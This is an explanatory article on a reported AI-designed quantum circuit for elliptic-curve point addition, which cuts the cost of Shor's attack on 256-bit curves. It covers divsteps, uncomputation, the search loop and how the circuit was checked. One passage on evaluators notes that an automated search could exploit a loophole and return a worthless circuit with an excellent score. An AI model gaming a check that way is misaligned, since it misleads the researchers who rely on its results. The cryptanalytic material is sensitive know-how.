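# Claude Mythos 5's quantum circuit for elliptic-curve arithmetic (October 2026)

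## What was reported, and what is a quantum circuit for elliptic curves?

In October 2026 four researchers reported that Claude Mythos 5, a large language model from the AI company Anthropic, had designed a quantum circuit for adding points on a 256-bit elliptic curve. Point addition takes up most of the work in the standard quantum attack on elliptic-curve cryptography, which secures much of the internet's traffic and the signatures of Bitcoin and Ethereum. Compared with the published design that uses the fewest qubits, the new circuit needs about 17 times fewer Toffoli gates, its most resource-intensive logic operations, and about 12 percent more qubits. Antipov (2026) gave the same two ratios in *53 часа на задачу, над которой ученые бились годами*, on a Russian security news site. The circuit is a design on paper with a count of its parts, and no quantum computer has run it, as 林 (2026)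 pointed out in a Taiwanese news report, *Claude提出新量子電路，如何省下計算過程的「草稿」？*

Gu, Kemeny and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering state-of-the-art quantum circuits with large language models*, had a language model propose circuits and a separate program verify and score them. Their preprint went online on 15 October, and Anthropic published an explanatory post, *Designing more efficient quantum circuits with Claude* (2026), on 16 October. Andi Gu, of Harvard's physics department and its quantum institute, led the work as a member of Anthropic's STEM Fellows Program. Alek Kemeny, a quantum physicist at Anthropic, was Gu's mentor. Co-authors Susanne Yelin and Mikhail Lukin are also at Harvard, and Lukin lists a second affiliation with QuEra Computing, a company that builds quantum computers. Nobody ran the circuit on hardware, so the work did not involve QuEra's machines.

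Claude Mythos 5 came out in June 2026, together with Claude Fable 5, a general-use version with more limits on what users can do, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *Behold Mythos!*. Gu and colleagues gave Mythos 5 eight circuit-design tasks from numerical computation, chemistry, optimization, physics simulation and number theory. In seven of them, its circuits used fewer gates and fewer qubits than the best earlier ones. In the eighth, the elliptic-curve task, it improved the tradeoff between gates and qubits by finding a new way to carry out modular inversion, the hardest step in point addition, but it found no single circuit that was best on every measure. The headline ratio compares its result with the circuit in *Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Space-Efficient Point Addition* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026). That circuit needs only 835 qubits but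 a great many gates, which is a large part of why the factor is as high as 17.

### What the curves protect

Elliptic-curve cryptography is a family of encryption and signature schemes that dates from the mid-1980s. The schemes have spread because their keys are short. By the US standards that Luo and colleagues cite, a 256-bit curve is about as secure as a 3,072-bit modulus in RSA, the older public-key system. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, a 2026 white paper from a group led by Google, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues list uses beyond cryptocurrencies, including web traffic, encrypted messaging, software and firmware updates, electronic passports, administrators' log-ins to cloud servers and the authentication of domain names. Bitcoin and Ethereum signatures rely on one particular 256-bit curve, secp256k1.

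An elliptic curve here is the set of pairs (x, y) that satisfy an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b, in arithmetic that wraps around at a large prime p, as hours do at twelve. For secp256k1, a is 0, b is 7 and p is a prime just below 2²⁵⁶. These pairs, together with one extra point that acts as zero, are the curve's points, and the rule for adding them is called point addition. The straight line through two points meets the curve at a third, and flipping the sign of that third point's y gives the sum. Wrap-around arithmetic leaves no smooth curve to draw on, but the formulas are the same.

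Adding a point P to itself k times gives a multiple, written [k]P. A key pair is a secret number k, the private key, and the point Q = [k]P, the public key, where P is a base point that everyone knows. The documentation of Qualtran, a software library for quantum algorithms, describes key pairs this way. Computing Q from k is quick, since repeated doubling reaches even a 256-bit multiple in a few hundred additions. Recovering k from Q is the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem, and no one has found a fast way to solve it on an ordinary computer. The best general methods take roughly the square root of p steps, or about 2¹²⁸ for a 256-bit curve, which is far more than any machine can perform.

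### Where Shor's algorithm spends its effort

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor published a quantum algorithm that solves discrete logarithm problems in a number of steps that grows only modestly with the length of the key. Schrottenloher (2026) describes how it works on an elliptic curve in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*. The quantum computer first prepares two registers in a superposition, or combination, of all pairs of numbers (u, v). It then computes the point [u]P + [v]Q for all those pairs together. Because Q is [k]P, where k is the secret, this point equals [u + kv]P. Many pairs therefore give the same point, and the spacing of those pairs depends on k. A quantum Fourier transform converts this regular spacing into a pattern that a measurement can detect. One run yields k more than half the time.

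The Fourier transform takes few resources, and designers can run it with a single control qubit that the circuit reuses. Nearly all the work is in computing [u]P + [v]Q, which the circuit does as a long series of point additions. A plain version for an n-bit key has 2n + 2 of them, or 514 for 256 bits. Recent designs take 16 bits at a time and look up precomputed points in a table, which reduces the number to 28 in Schrottenloher's count for secp256k1. Each addition adds to the total gate count but reuses the same qubits, so one point addition needs nearly as many qubits as the whole algorithm.

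Division uses most of the resources needed for point addition. The usual formulas, restated in *Space-Efficient Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Resource Estimation* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026), start with the slope of the line through the two points, (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁). A few multiplications and subtractions then give the coordinates of the sum. Wrap-around arithmetic has no fractions, so dividing by a number means multiplying by its inverse, the number that gives 1 when multiplied by it. Finding that inverse is called modular inversion.

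林 uses the modulus 7 as a toy case. The inverse of 3 is 5, because 3 × 5 is 15, which leaves remainder 1 on division by 7. To add the points (2, 2) and (5, 3) on the curve y² = x³ + 3 modulo 7, we first find the slope of the line through them. The line rises by 1 while x grows by 3, so the slope is 1 divided by 3, or 1 × 5 = 5. The new x is 5² − 2 − 5 = 18, which is 4 modulo 7, and the new y is 5 × (2 − 4) − 2 = −12, which is 2 modulo 7. The sum is (4, 2), which is also on the curve. The division by 3 is the only step that isn't routine arithmetic.

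With a modulus of 7, one can find the inverse by trying every candidate. A 256-bit modulus requires a faster method, and the classic one is Euclid's algorithm for greatest common divisors, in an extended form that also yields the inverse. It divides the modulus by the number, then the number by the remainder, then that remainder by the next, until the remainder is 1. Inverting 3 modulo 7 takes one division. Since 7 = 2 × 3 + 1, we have 1 = 7 − 2 × 3, so the inverse is −2, which is 5 modulo 7. Inverting 5 modulo 7 takes two divisions. A 256-bit number typically takes about 150, each on long numbers, and the exact number of divisions depends on the input.

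Multiplication and inversion both need a number of gates that grows with the square of the key length, but Schrottenloher notes that the constant factor is noticeably larger for inversion. Inversion also accounts for most of the memory. In the July design of Luo and colleagues, the low-qubit baseline, inversion needs space for about two full-length numbers, and the entire point addition needs space for about three. Some methods avoid inversion altogether. Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher published one in 2026 that represents the points differently, but Luo and colleagues report that it uses more than a hundred times as many gates as their own design.

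### Qubits and Toffoli gates

A qubit is the quantum counterpart of a bit. A physical qubit is a single piece of hardware, which can be an atom, a superconducting circuit or a particle of light, and all of these are noisy. A logical qubit is an error-corrected qubit, which engineers build by spreading its state over many physical qubits and continually checking them for faults. Babbush and colleagues estimated that circuits of 1,200 to 1,450 logical qubits for breaking a 256-bit curve would fit on fewer than half a million physical qubits, if the hardware is superconducting and errs about once in a thousand operations. Anthropic says existing machines have hundreds to thousands of physical qubits. All the figures for the Claude circuit are for logical qubits. Its qubit count is the largest number of logical qubits it holds at any one time and doesn't include the physical qubits needed to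 build them.

A quantum circuit is a fixed list of operations, called gates, on qubits. It is closer to a program than to physical wiring. For arithmetic, the important gate is the Toffoli gate, which acts on three qubits and flips one of them if the other two are both 1. This lets it compute a logical AND, which a computer needs to work out the carries in an addition or the partial products in a multiplication. Together with simpler gates that flip a bit either unconditionally or depending on one other bit, the Toffoli gate can carry out any calculation that an ordinary computer can do.

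Designers count Toffoli gates because of error correction. The common codes let a machine apply simpler gates to logical qubits with little overhead, but a Toffoli gate also requires several T gates, which are much harder to perform reliably. In 2018 Craig Gidney wrote in *Halving the cost of quantum addition* that T gates account for most of the resources needed to compute with the surface code, a leading error-correction scheme, and the resource estimates of 2026 still follow that reasoning. The Toffoli count is a rule of thumb, since it leaves out how many gates can run at the same time, how far apart the qubits are and how long each step takes. Unlike quantum circuits in general, circuits of Toffoli gates can be simulated quickly on an ordinary computer when the input is a single definite value, so researchers can test them long before a machine exists that could run them.

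### No branching and no erasing

Gu and colleagues name two constraints on quantum arithmetic that ordinary programs do not have. One is that a circuit cannot branch on a value in superposition. An ordinary program can inspect an intermediate result and run different code depending on what it finds. In Shor's algorithm an intermediate result is a superposition of many values, and measuring it would destroy the superposition that the final Fourier transform depends on. So the gates run in the same order for every input. Where a programmer would write an "if", a circuit designer uses gates that act only when a control qubit is 1, and these add to the gate count whether or not they act.

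This is awkward for Euclid's algorithm, because the number of divisions depends on the input. Suppose a register modulo 7 holds 3 and 5 in superposition. The 3 needs one division and the 5 needs two, so the circuit must contain two rounds and switch off the second for the 3. At 256 bits it must contain enough rounds for the slowest inputs, which is wasteful for all the others. Shor's algorithm tolerates a few wrong answers, which allows some savings. Schrottenloher's circuits fail by design on a small fraction of random inputs, and Gu and colleagues likewise observe that a designer who can accept a bounded error rate can leave out parts of the circuit that only rare inputs would need.

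The other constraint is that a quantum circuit cannot erase information. Quantum gates are reversible, so one can always work out the input from the output. Overwriting a number is not reversible, and neither is an ordinary AND, since an output of 0 could have come from any of three inputs. The Toffoli gate gets round this by keeping both inputs and putting the result on a third qubit. But a long calculation then accumulates intermediate values, which remain entangled with the answer and carry information about which input produced it. If the circuit leaves them in place, pairs (u, v) that should combine in the Fourier transform fail to do so, and the pattern that would reveal k disappears.

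The remedy is uncomputation, in which the circuit computes its answer, stores it in a clean register, and then runs the earlier steps backwards until every temporary qubit returns to its starting value and can be reused. 林 compares the temporary values to scratch paper that someone has to tidy away according to rules after finishing a sum. Clearing these values frees qubits but takes additional gates.

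A circuit can use fewer registers by taking more steps. For example, suppose a calculation has four steps, each of which needs the previous step's result and writes its own result into a fresh register. The simple plan is to do all four steps and then undo the third, second and first. This takes seven steps and uses four registers at the peak. Another plan undoes the first step as soon as the second is complete, which frees a register. But undoing the second step at the end requires the first step's result, so the circuit must redo the first step and then undo it again. This plan takes nine steps and uses three registers at the peak. Longer calculations allow many more such plans, and the repeated work grows quickly when the number of registers is tightly limited.

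Designers face the same choice between saving qubits and saving gates at every scale. Gidney's adder uses four T gates to store the AND of two qubits on a helper qubit and none to clear it afterwards. This saves gates, but the helper has to stay in place until it is cleared. The quantum-computing company PsiQuantum makes the choice a setting in its arithmetic library. According to the library's *Reference*, an adder can either release its helper qubits at once or keep them and use fewer gates. For a full attack, Babbush and colleagues gave two estimates, one with at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates and the other with at most 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates.

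The choice is hardest in modular inversion. What each round of Euclid's algorithm does depends on the numbers at that point, so the circuit needs a record of what it did to run the rounds backwards. In Schrottenloher's design, this record takes, at its most compact, a little over twice as many qubits as the number being inverted has bits, or more than 500 qubits for a 256-bit curve. Luo and colleagues got the total lower by packing the algorithm's working values into shared registers and moving the boundaries between them as some values shrink and others grow. Arithmetic on numbers that keep changing position is laborious, and they name it among the parts of their circuit where others might still save a substantial number of gates.

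## How did Claude search for the circuit, and what did people contribute?

Until recently, people designed circuits like these by hand. In the Google Quantum AI paper *Leveraging verifiable structure in quantum circuits to find more efficient compilations* (2026), Khattar, Rubin and colleagues noted that a researcher could spend months on one subroutine and prove it correct step by step. Automated optimizers helped, but most take a finished circuit and apply rewriting rules that leave its function unchanged. Gu and colleagues point out that this limits them to variations on that circuit. For example, such an optimizer can trim a circuit built on Euclid's algorithm, but it won't replace the algorithm with another method.

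Google DeepMind's AlphaTensor-Quantum, published in 2025, used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with rewards, to reduce the number of T gates in a given circuit. Each T gate corresponds to one piece of a certain three-dimensional table of numbers, so splitting the table into fewer pieces gives a circuit with fewer T gates. The system outperformed existing optimizers on standard arithmetic circuits. For multiplication in finite fields, it found a method similar to Karatsuba's, a well-known shortcut from the 1960s. But someone still had to supply the circuit, and the system aimed to reduce only the number of T gates.

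A language model can write a new program, but the program may be wrong. For quantum circuits in general this would be a serious obstacle, because an ordinary computer can't check them above roughly 40 qubits, according to Khattar and colleagues. Circuits of Toffoli gates are an exception, as noted above. Google's simulator, for example, builds an 86-million-gate circuit in under five seconds and runs 102,400 tests of a decoder in 150 seconds on one processor core. With checks this fast, a model can try many wrong designs before it finds a good one.

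### The search loop

The researchers wrote a plain-language specification by hand for each of the eight tasks. Claude started from a blank program rather than from the best published circuit. An evolutionary framework, reportedly the open-source package OpenEvolve, ran the search. Such a framework keeps a collection of candidate programs, picks promising ones as the basis for new variants, and retains the variants that score well. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two earlier systems from Google DeepMind, had used the same principle to improve on the best known constructions in mathematics.

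Each candidate is a Python program that generates a circuit when it runs. The circuits can have millions of gates, too many to write out one at a time, but a short loop can produce thousands of them. Changing one line of the program can therefore alter the whole circuit. The model works on the method of construction, where it can change the algorithm, and the program generates the individual gates.

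Each round starts a new session of Claude Mythos 5. Claude writes and runs code, and consults a reference answer from an ordinary classical program that computes the same function. It may also give parts of the work to subagents, which are other model sessions with narrower assignments. The evaluator then tests the candidate and returns a score and any errors, which guide the next attempt. Because each session starts fresh, the search's progress has to be stored outside the model, in the saved programs and their scores.

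The search also explores several approaches at once and keeps useful candidates, as 林 describes. This helps it find new designs, because an unfamiliar design usually starts out worse than a polished version of a familiar one. A search that kept only its current best program would discard the unfamiliar design before anyone could improve it. *Automating quantum circuit optimization with AI agents* (Crichigno and Flammia, 2026) describes that simpler procedure, known as an autoresearch loop, in which an agent modifies a program and keeps only improvements.

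### The cost product

The score is the Toffoli count multiplied by the qubit count, and lower is better. In the public results that 林 cites, one of the elliptic-curve circuits has 4,006,673 Toffoli gates and 935 qubits, so its score is about 3.7 billion. It has 17 times fewer Toffoli gates and 12 percent more qubits than the low-qubit baseline, which makes its score about 15 times lower.

The score multiplies the two counts to balance operations against space. Counting only gates would favor circuits that keep every intermediate value in memory, while counting only qubits would favor circuits that repeatedly recompute the same values. If a machine performs its Toffoli gates one after another, the gate count determines how long the calculation takes, so the product roughly measures how many qubits the calculation occupies and for how long.

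For the four-step calculation described earlier, the plan with seven steps and four registers has a product of 28, and the one with nine steps and three registers has a product of 27. The second therefore scores slightly better in the search, but a designer with plenty of memory would choose the first because it takes fewer steps.

The right score for a circuit depends on the hardware and the application, as Gu and colleagues say. The cost product treats doubling the gates as balanced by halving the qubits, but a circuit that needs more qubits than a machine has cannot run on it, however few gates the circuit uses. Khattar and colleagues give qubits more weight than gates when they score a decoder. Crichigno and Flammia report each cost separately, because a search can improve a weighted sum by trading one cost against another. The elliptic-curve search produced several circuits with different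 balances of gates and qubits, so readers can choose among them without relying on the cost product.

### The 53-hour run

The search for the elliptic-curve circuit took about 53 hours. In Antipov's account, Claude proposed that the circuit could work out some of its earlier steps from the numbers it still held, which would save the qubits needed to record them. The first rules Claude found for this worked only on small examples. It then used mathematical analysis to derive a general formula, tested it numerically and wrote a proof of it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs.

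People wrote the initial brief and occasionally prompted Claude to think more broadly, but they did not intervene during ordinary rounds. Anthropic described Claude as conservative by nature, and the prompts addressed this tendency. In a search like this one, a conservative model would keep refining a design that already works when a different one might do much better.

Anthropic says Claude worked "largely on its own", which seems a fair description of the design work. Claude wrote the circuit, found the formula and produced the proof, and a request to think more broadly contains no mathematics. Such a request can still be valuable, because days of searching can go into polishing a mediocre design, and experienced researchers are good at recognizing when to try something else. The request would deserve more credit if it came just before Claude gave up an unpromising approach than if it came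 while the search was going well.

People did much of their work before the 53 hours began. The researchers chose problems that suited the method, wrote the specifications, decided how often a circuit could fail, selected the score and supplied the evaluator. Evaluators are hard to get right. Crichigno and Flammia had an AI agent build three in dialogue with a researcher, then tested them on a solved case, deliberately broken solutions and published results, and found defects in two. One evaluator checked only part of what a circuit did, so a circuit that skipped its uncomputation would have passed with half the resources it should have needed. A long automated search could easily have found that loophole and returned a worthless circuit with an excellent score.

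Claude could also build on published research. Daniel Bernstein and Bo-Yin Yang published divsteps, the inversion method in the new circuit, for ordinary computers in 2019. The starting program was blank, but Claude had probably encountered much of the earlier work on modular inversion in its training data. Human designers rely on earlier work too, so this doesn't diminish the result. However, the comparison in Antipov's headline between 53 hours of computing and years of human effort is misleading, because the run started from what those years had produced. The 53 hours also exclude the time people spent preparing the task.

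Outsiders can check the circuit more easily than they can check how Claude found it. 林 notes that the task rules, reference functions, candidate circuits and testing tools are public, and that an ordinary computer is enough to start working with them. Repeating the whole search would also require many calls to a model and the computing power to support them, so the evidence for Claude's independence is mostly the researchers' own account.

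### The other seven tasks

All eight tasks are what Gu and colleagues call computational primitives, small routines that account for most of the resources that larger quantum algorithms use. Anthropic says some of the new designs improve on the best published ones by an order of magnitude or more. The table compares three of those tasks with the elliptic-curve task.

| Task | Reported gain | Qubits |
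|---|---|---|
| Angle rotation | About 32 times | Fewer than before |
| Gaussian function (the bell curve) | About 39 times | Fewer than before |
| Reed–Solomon decoder | About 12 times, from 5.1 million to 440,000 Toffoli gates | Fewer than before |
| Elliptic-curve point addition | About 17 times fewer Toffoli gates than the low-qubit baseline | About 12 percent more than that baseline |

The sizes of these gains are hard to compare, because a large ratio can reflect a weak starting point as well as a strong new design. In one of Crichigno and Flammia's own problems, a simple rule beat the published reference on every example they tested, before any agent had begun to compete. They recorded this so that nobody would read too much into later improvements. The same caution applies to the 39-fold gain, since researchers may have put much less effort into circuits for the bell curve than into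 circuits for breaking cryptography.

The Reed–Solomon decoder is the best comparison with the elliptic-curve work because Claude made a similar change in both. Reed–Solomon codes protect data against errors, for example in QR codes. Here the decoder is a subroutine of decoded quantum interferometry, a quantum algorithm for optimization problems. The earlier circuit used the extended form of Euclid's algorithm. Claude switched to the Berlekamp–Massey algorithm, an established method that repeats similar steps a fixed number of times, whatever the input. After further changes, the most resource-intensive part of the decoder needed about a twelfth as many gates.

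Two figures that have become associated with the elliptic-curve circuit, 403 million checks and 19 qubits, describe the decoder. Both appear directly beneath the headline about breaking cryptography in Antipov's article, but the body of the article attributes them to the decoder. Claude ran 403 million simulations to see how much memory the decoder needs in practice, and found that it almost always has to store only one exceptional intermediate value. The decoder's circuit reserves 19 qubits for that value, whereas preparing for the worst case would take hundreds. About one run in 10,000 needs more memory and ends in an error, which the task's rules allow.

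### Similar searches by other groups

Several groups were working along the same lines in the autumn of 2026. Khattar and colleagues described the general approach in a paper dated 22 October, a week after the Claude preprint appeared, and set up a public competition with $150,000 in prizes on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests. One of the three problems is again a Reed–Solomon decoder. The others are an inverse square root for simulating fusion reactors and a set of lookup tables and rotations for chemistry. The team improved on the published designs using AI agents and is withholding its full solutions until the competition ends. The competition is modeled on ecdsa.fail, an open contest for point-addition circuits in which people without a background in quantum computing made progress with the help of AI agents.

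Crichigno and Flammia's study followed a day later. Both work at the quantum-software company Phasecraft, and Flammia is also at Virginia Tech. Their competing agents were also built on Claude models but worked on different problems. One was to represent electrons and similar particles on qubits using as few resources as possible. On a grid of 225 sites, the best solution used 37 percent fewer resources than the standard encoding and 23 percent fewer than a leading optimizer's solution. Another was to move the contents of qubits around a chip so that the right ones end up next to each other. On a grid of 64 qubits, the agents' solution needed 73 percent fewer exchanges than the standard method.

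These problems allow an exact check of every solution, which Crichigno and Flammia regard as essential because a search can exploit any gap in a test based on samples. But exact checking limits the choice of problems, since a circuit for 256-bit arithmetic has far too many possible inputs to try them all. In the study, agents left written notes with their programs, and later agents built on both. The record for the 225-site grid came from the last of six programs, each of which added one idea to the code before it. Readers can therefore see where each improvement came from, which is harder when only the final circuit is available.

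Google DeepMind's search, published in November, uses proofs instead of sample tests. *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (Kohli, 2026) describes a library of quantum programs in Lean. Agents write new programs to meet a formal specification, and must prove that each program is correct and how many resources it uses. Such a proof covers every input, including those at sizes that no existing computer could test. The Lean proof in the Claude project covers only some of the mathematics behind the inversion method, not the complete circuit or its gate count.

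DeepMind's agents are also organized differently. They work in teams, share results through wikis and discuss ideas at conferences. Kohli reports improvements of up to 1.4 times for parallel search, 290 times for quantum arithmetic, and 11 times for simulations relevant to fusion, 8 times for those relevant to photochemistry and 2.5 times for those relevant to how the body processes drugs. The factor of 290 can't be compared with Claude's factor of 17, because the two projects measured themselves against different earlier designs. Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush (2026) presented DeepMind's work to a wider audience in *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification*.

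All of these arithmetic circuits use logical qubits and assume that error correction works. *Agentic AI for Discovering Fault-Tolerant Quantum Circuits* (2026) covers a search for the circuits that prepare and manipulate those error-corrected qubits. There too, a language model writes and evolves Python programs that generate circuits, and in several cases the results match or improve on existing circuits. Other researchers have since applied language models to the design of circuits for factoring a 2,048-bit RSA modulus, in *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* (2026), which cites the Claude paper.

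## What is new in the design?

The circuit differs from earlier elliptic-curve circuits mainly in how it performs modular inversion. It uses divsteps, an existing method from ordinary cryptographic software, but stores only part of the record that a quantum version would seem to need and computes the rest from the numbers it still holds. Gu and colleagues call this a new reversible architecture, meaning a new way for the circuit to store and clear its intermediate values.

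### Divsteps

Euclid's algorithm causes trouble in ordinary software too. The number of divisions, and therefore the running time, depends on the input, so an attacker who can time the calculation may learn something about a secret key. Cryptographic programmers therefore prefer constant-time code, which performs the same sequence of operations for every input. One constant-time way to invert a number modulo p uses Fermat's little theorem, which implies that raising the number to the power p − 2 gives its inverse. Modulo 7, for example, the inverse of 3 is 5, because 3⁵ is 243, which leaves remainder 5 when divided by 7. For a 256-bit prime, this method takes more than 250 long multiplications.

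Bernstein and Yang's *Fast constant-time gcd computation and modular inversion* (2019) gave a version of Euclid's algorithm that runs in constant time. This version sped up inversion for Curve25519, a popular elliptic curve for which specialists had thought Fermat's method was much more efficient.

Their method repeats a small operation called a division step, or divstep. *safegcd_implementation.md* explains it for programmers who work on libsecp256k1, the library that Bitcoin's main software uses for signatures. The step acts on two whole numbers, the first of which is always odd, and a small counter. If the second number is even, the step halves it. If the second number is odd, the step adds or subtracts the first number to make it even, then halves the result. In some of the odd cases, depending on the counter, the old second number also replaces the first. None of this changes the greatest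 common divisor of the pair. Eventually the second number reaches 0, and the first is then the greatest common divisor, apart from a possible minus sign.

The guide works through an example with the pair 21 and 14. The first step halves 14 to get 7. Since 7 is odd, the second step moves it into first place and puts (7 − 21)/2, or −7, in second place. The third step adds 7 to −7 and halves the sum, which gives 0. The first number is now 7, the greatest common divisor of 21 and 14. To invert a number, a program starts with the modulus and that number. It makes matching changes to another pair of values and reads the inverse from that pair at the end.

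Different inputs still need different numbers of steps. Inverting 3 modulo 7 takes five steps, and inverting 5 takes six. But once the second number is 0, further steps don't change the first number, so a program that always runs six steps inverts both correctly. For 256-bit inputs, Bernstein and Yang proved that 741 steps are always enough, and a later analysis lowered the figure to 724, so a program can run 724 steps whatever the input.

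The choice of what to do at each step also depends only on the counter and the last binary digit of the second number, whereas Euclid's algorithm has to divide or compare long numbers. This makes the method fast on ordinary processors, because a program can plan 62 steps from the last 62 binary digits of each number, using arithmetic that fits in a 64-bit processor, and only then update the long numbers. The programmers of libsecp256k1 replace the remaining "if" statements with operations that treat every case alike. They also run automated tests in case the compiler, the program that translates their code for the processor, has put the branches back.

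### The branch history

A method that repeats the same step a fixed number of times suits a quantum circuit in one respect, because the circuit has to apply the same gates to every input. A circuit that holds 3 and 5 in superposition can run six steps on both, without switching any of them off for the 3. But constant-time software, which works this way, is hard to turn into a quantum circuit because it treats odd and even numbers differently and overwrites old values, which a quantum circuit cannot do.

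A simpler rule has the same problem. Suppose each step halves a number, first subtracting 1 if it is odd. Both 6 and 7 become 3. It is impossible to tell from the 3 alone which number it came from, so a reversible circuit has to keep an extra bit that records whether it subtracted 1. Each step adds another bit to the record. After three steps, all the numbers from 0 to 7 have become 0, and the circuit needs three recorded bits to recover the starting number. Those bits are the starting number's binary digits, so the calculation has only moved all the information into the record.

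Each division step likewise takes one of three branches. Even at one bit per step, a complete record of 724 steps would occupy 724 qubits, nearly three times the length of the number being inverted. The compact record in Schrottenloher's circuit, which uses Euclid's algorithm, takes a little over 500. The comparison is rough, since 724 is a worst-case figure and Schrottenloher's circuit accepts occasional failures, but it suggests why Gu and colleagues describe divsteps as previously impractical for reversible arithmetic on integers. The regularity of divsteps helps ordinary software, which can discard the long record that comes with it.

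### Recovering branches from current values

Sometimes the result of a step is enough to determine which branch the circuit took. For example, the same halving rule could be limited to the numbers from 0 to 9, with 5 added whenever the starting number is odd. Then 6 becomes 3 and 7 becomes 8. Even numbers end up between 0 and 4 and odd numbers between 5 and 9, so the circuit can reverse the step without storing an extra bit.

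A circuit can clear a temporary bit if it can recompute that bit from values it is keeping anyway. It can then reuse the qubit immediately, instead of holding the bit until the earlier steps run backwards.

Claude's circuit applies this principle to part of the branch history of divsteps. The relation between the current values and the earlier branches is much less obvious for divsteps than for the toy rule, and finding it was the mathematical part of the work. According to 林's summary of the notes published with the code, the circuit recovers the branches that take little computation to recover and stores those that take more.

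Recovering a bit takes gates. Even in the toy example, the circuit needs Toffoli gates to compare the result with 5. Storing the bit avoids this calculation but occupies a qubit for as long as the record lasts. A designer can therefore use fewer qubits by recovering more of the history, or fewer gates by storing more of it. 林 connects this choice with the different balances of gates and qubits among the published circuits.

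The saving in memory is substantial. The 935-qubit circuit carries out a whole point addition, including clearing its temporary values. A complete worst-case record of 724 bits would leave 211 of those qubits, too few to hold even one 256-bit number. Schrottenloher's circuit, in contrast, stores every choice, but a second part of the circuit uses that record to build the inverse.

### How Claude found the formula

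Antipov reports that Claude's early recovery rules worked only on small examples. With a small modulus, one can run every possible input, list the branches and look for a pattern, but the pattern may be a coincidence that doesn't hold for larger numbers. For example, n² + n + 41 is prime for every n from 0 to 39 but not for n = 40. A 256-bit modulus has far too many inputs to list, and the calculation runs for hundreds of steps, so a rule that fits the small cases has many more chances to fail.

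The general formula came from new algebraic relations that Claude derived between the quantities in the calculation. Testing it numerically before writing the Lean proof made sense, because a numerical test can expose a wrong formula in seconds and save the effort of trying to prove it.

This part of the search probably depended more on Claude's mathematical reasoning than on the evolutionary procedure around it. A search that keeps the better-scoring programs works well when partial improvements raise the score. But a recovery rule that is right for small numbers and wrong for large ones produces a circuit that fails its tests at 256 bits, however few qubits it uses. The score could measure the value of a finished circuit, but it gave little guidance on how to correct the formula. The search did give Claude a reason to look for a formula, since every qubit removed from the record lowered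 the cost product.

### How much of it is new

The claim of novelty is narrower than some of the coverage suggests, because both divsteps and its use in quantum circuits predate Claude's design. Banegas, Bernstein and colleagues (2021) presented an optimized quantum version in *Concrete quantum cryptanalysis of binary elliptic curves*. Bernstein had also helped develop the original method. A preliminary version of the 2021 work appeared in co-author Iggy van Hoof's 2019 master's thesis. *New Space-Efficient Quantum Algorithm for Binary Elliptic Curves* (2023) used the method again, on the grounds that conditional branches generally require more helper qubits and more Toffoli gates.

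Those circuits were for binary curves, whose coordinates are polynomials with coefficients of 0 or 1. Adding two such polynomials means adding matching coefficients, with 1 + 1 equal to 0, so there are no carries. Banegas and colleagues count one simple gate per coefficient for an addition, with no Toffoli gates and no helper qubits. The coordinates on secp256k1 are integers modulo a large prime, and adding integers involves carries, which take Toffoli gates. Each division step on an odd number includes a long addition or subtraction, so the method needs considerably more Toffoli gates for integers. Success with binary curves therefore did not show that divsteps would be competitive on the curves that Bitcoin and Ethereum use.

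Gu and colleagues say that the search discovered a new reversible architecture for inversion in prime fields, which is arithmetic modulo a prime, and that this makes divsteps viable for reversible arithmetic on integers. They describe the method as previously impractical, so earlier circuits may have worked but needed too many resources. Designers of reversible circuits have long cleared temporary bits by recomputing them. Claude added a formula that makes this principle work for much of the history of integer divsteps, and a circuit in which the saving in qubits justifies the additional gates.

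The design adapts a known algorithm, as much good research in circuit design does, and the adaptation does not seem to have been obvious. People who design quantum attacks on elliptic curves knew the 2019 method well, and one of its inventors was among them. Even so, the leading published circuits for prime-field curves continued to use forms of Euclid's algorithm that store their choices or pack their working values more tightly. This is only modest evidence that the adaptation was not obvious, because it is hard to know how many people tried to adapt divsteps to integers and gave up.

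Someone may also have found a similar idea earlier and kept it private. Schrottenloher points out that the Google-led group released a cryptographic proof of its point-addition circuits' performance but no details of their architecture. Outsiders can't tell how those circuits perform inversion, so they can judge whether Claude's architecture is new only by comparing it with published designs.

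## How was the circuit checked, and what do the checks establish?

The main evidence that the circuit works is that it gave correct results on a large random sample of inputs. No outsiders did the checking. Gu and colleagues call their evaluator independent, but 林 explains that this only means it is separate from the model.

### Why an ordinary computer can run this circuit

To simulate a general quantum circuit, a computer has to store one number for every combination of the qubits' 0s and 1s. Forty qubits have about a trillion combinations, which take up roughly 18 terabytes of memory. For 935 qubits, the number of combinations has 282 digits, so no computer could store them. Khattar and colleagues also note that deciding whether two arbitrary quantum circuits do the same thing is QMA-complete, so researchers expect it to be hard even for quantum computers.

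The Claude circuit avoids this difficulty because its gates do not create superpositions. If it starts from one definite string of bits, each step turns that string into another and may also flip a plus or minus sign in front of it. A simulator therefore only has to store 935 bits and a sign, and update them gate by gate. The Google-led group behind the March white paper named such circuits "kickmix". Google's current kickmix simulator can run up to 512 inputs at once because each input needs only one bit per qubit.

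Shor's algorithm runs the circuit on a superposition of inputs. Because quantum mechanics is linear, the circuit acts on each part of the superposition as it would if that part were the whole input. A circuit that handles every definite input correctly, including the sign, therefore also handles every superposition of them correctly. Testing every definite input would be a complete check, but 256-bit coordinates allow too many inputs to try, so the evaluator tests a sample.

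### What the evaluator tests

For each sampled input, the evaluator compares the coordinates of the sum with those from the reference program. It also checks the sign, which physicists call the phase, and confirms that every temporary qubit has returned to 0. A circuit can produce the right coordinates and still fail either of the other two checks.

The temporary qubits matter because the leftover information described earlier would spoil the pattern that reveals the key. A wrong sign could also spoil the pattern, because the Fourier transform at the end of Shor's algorithm depends on signs. The Hadamard gate, a standard quantum gate, depends on them in the same way. It turns a qubit in an equal combination of 0 and 1 into a definite 0, but if the sign of the 1 part has flipped, it turns the qubit into a definite 1. Measuring the qubit just before the gate would not reveal the flip, because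 the result would be 0 half the time and 1 half the time in both cases.

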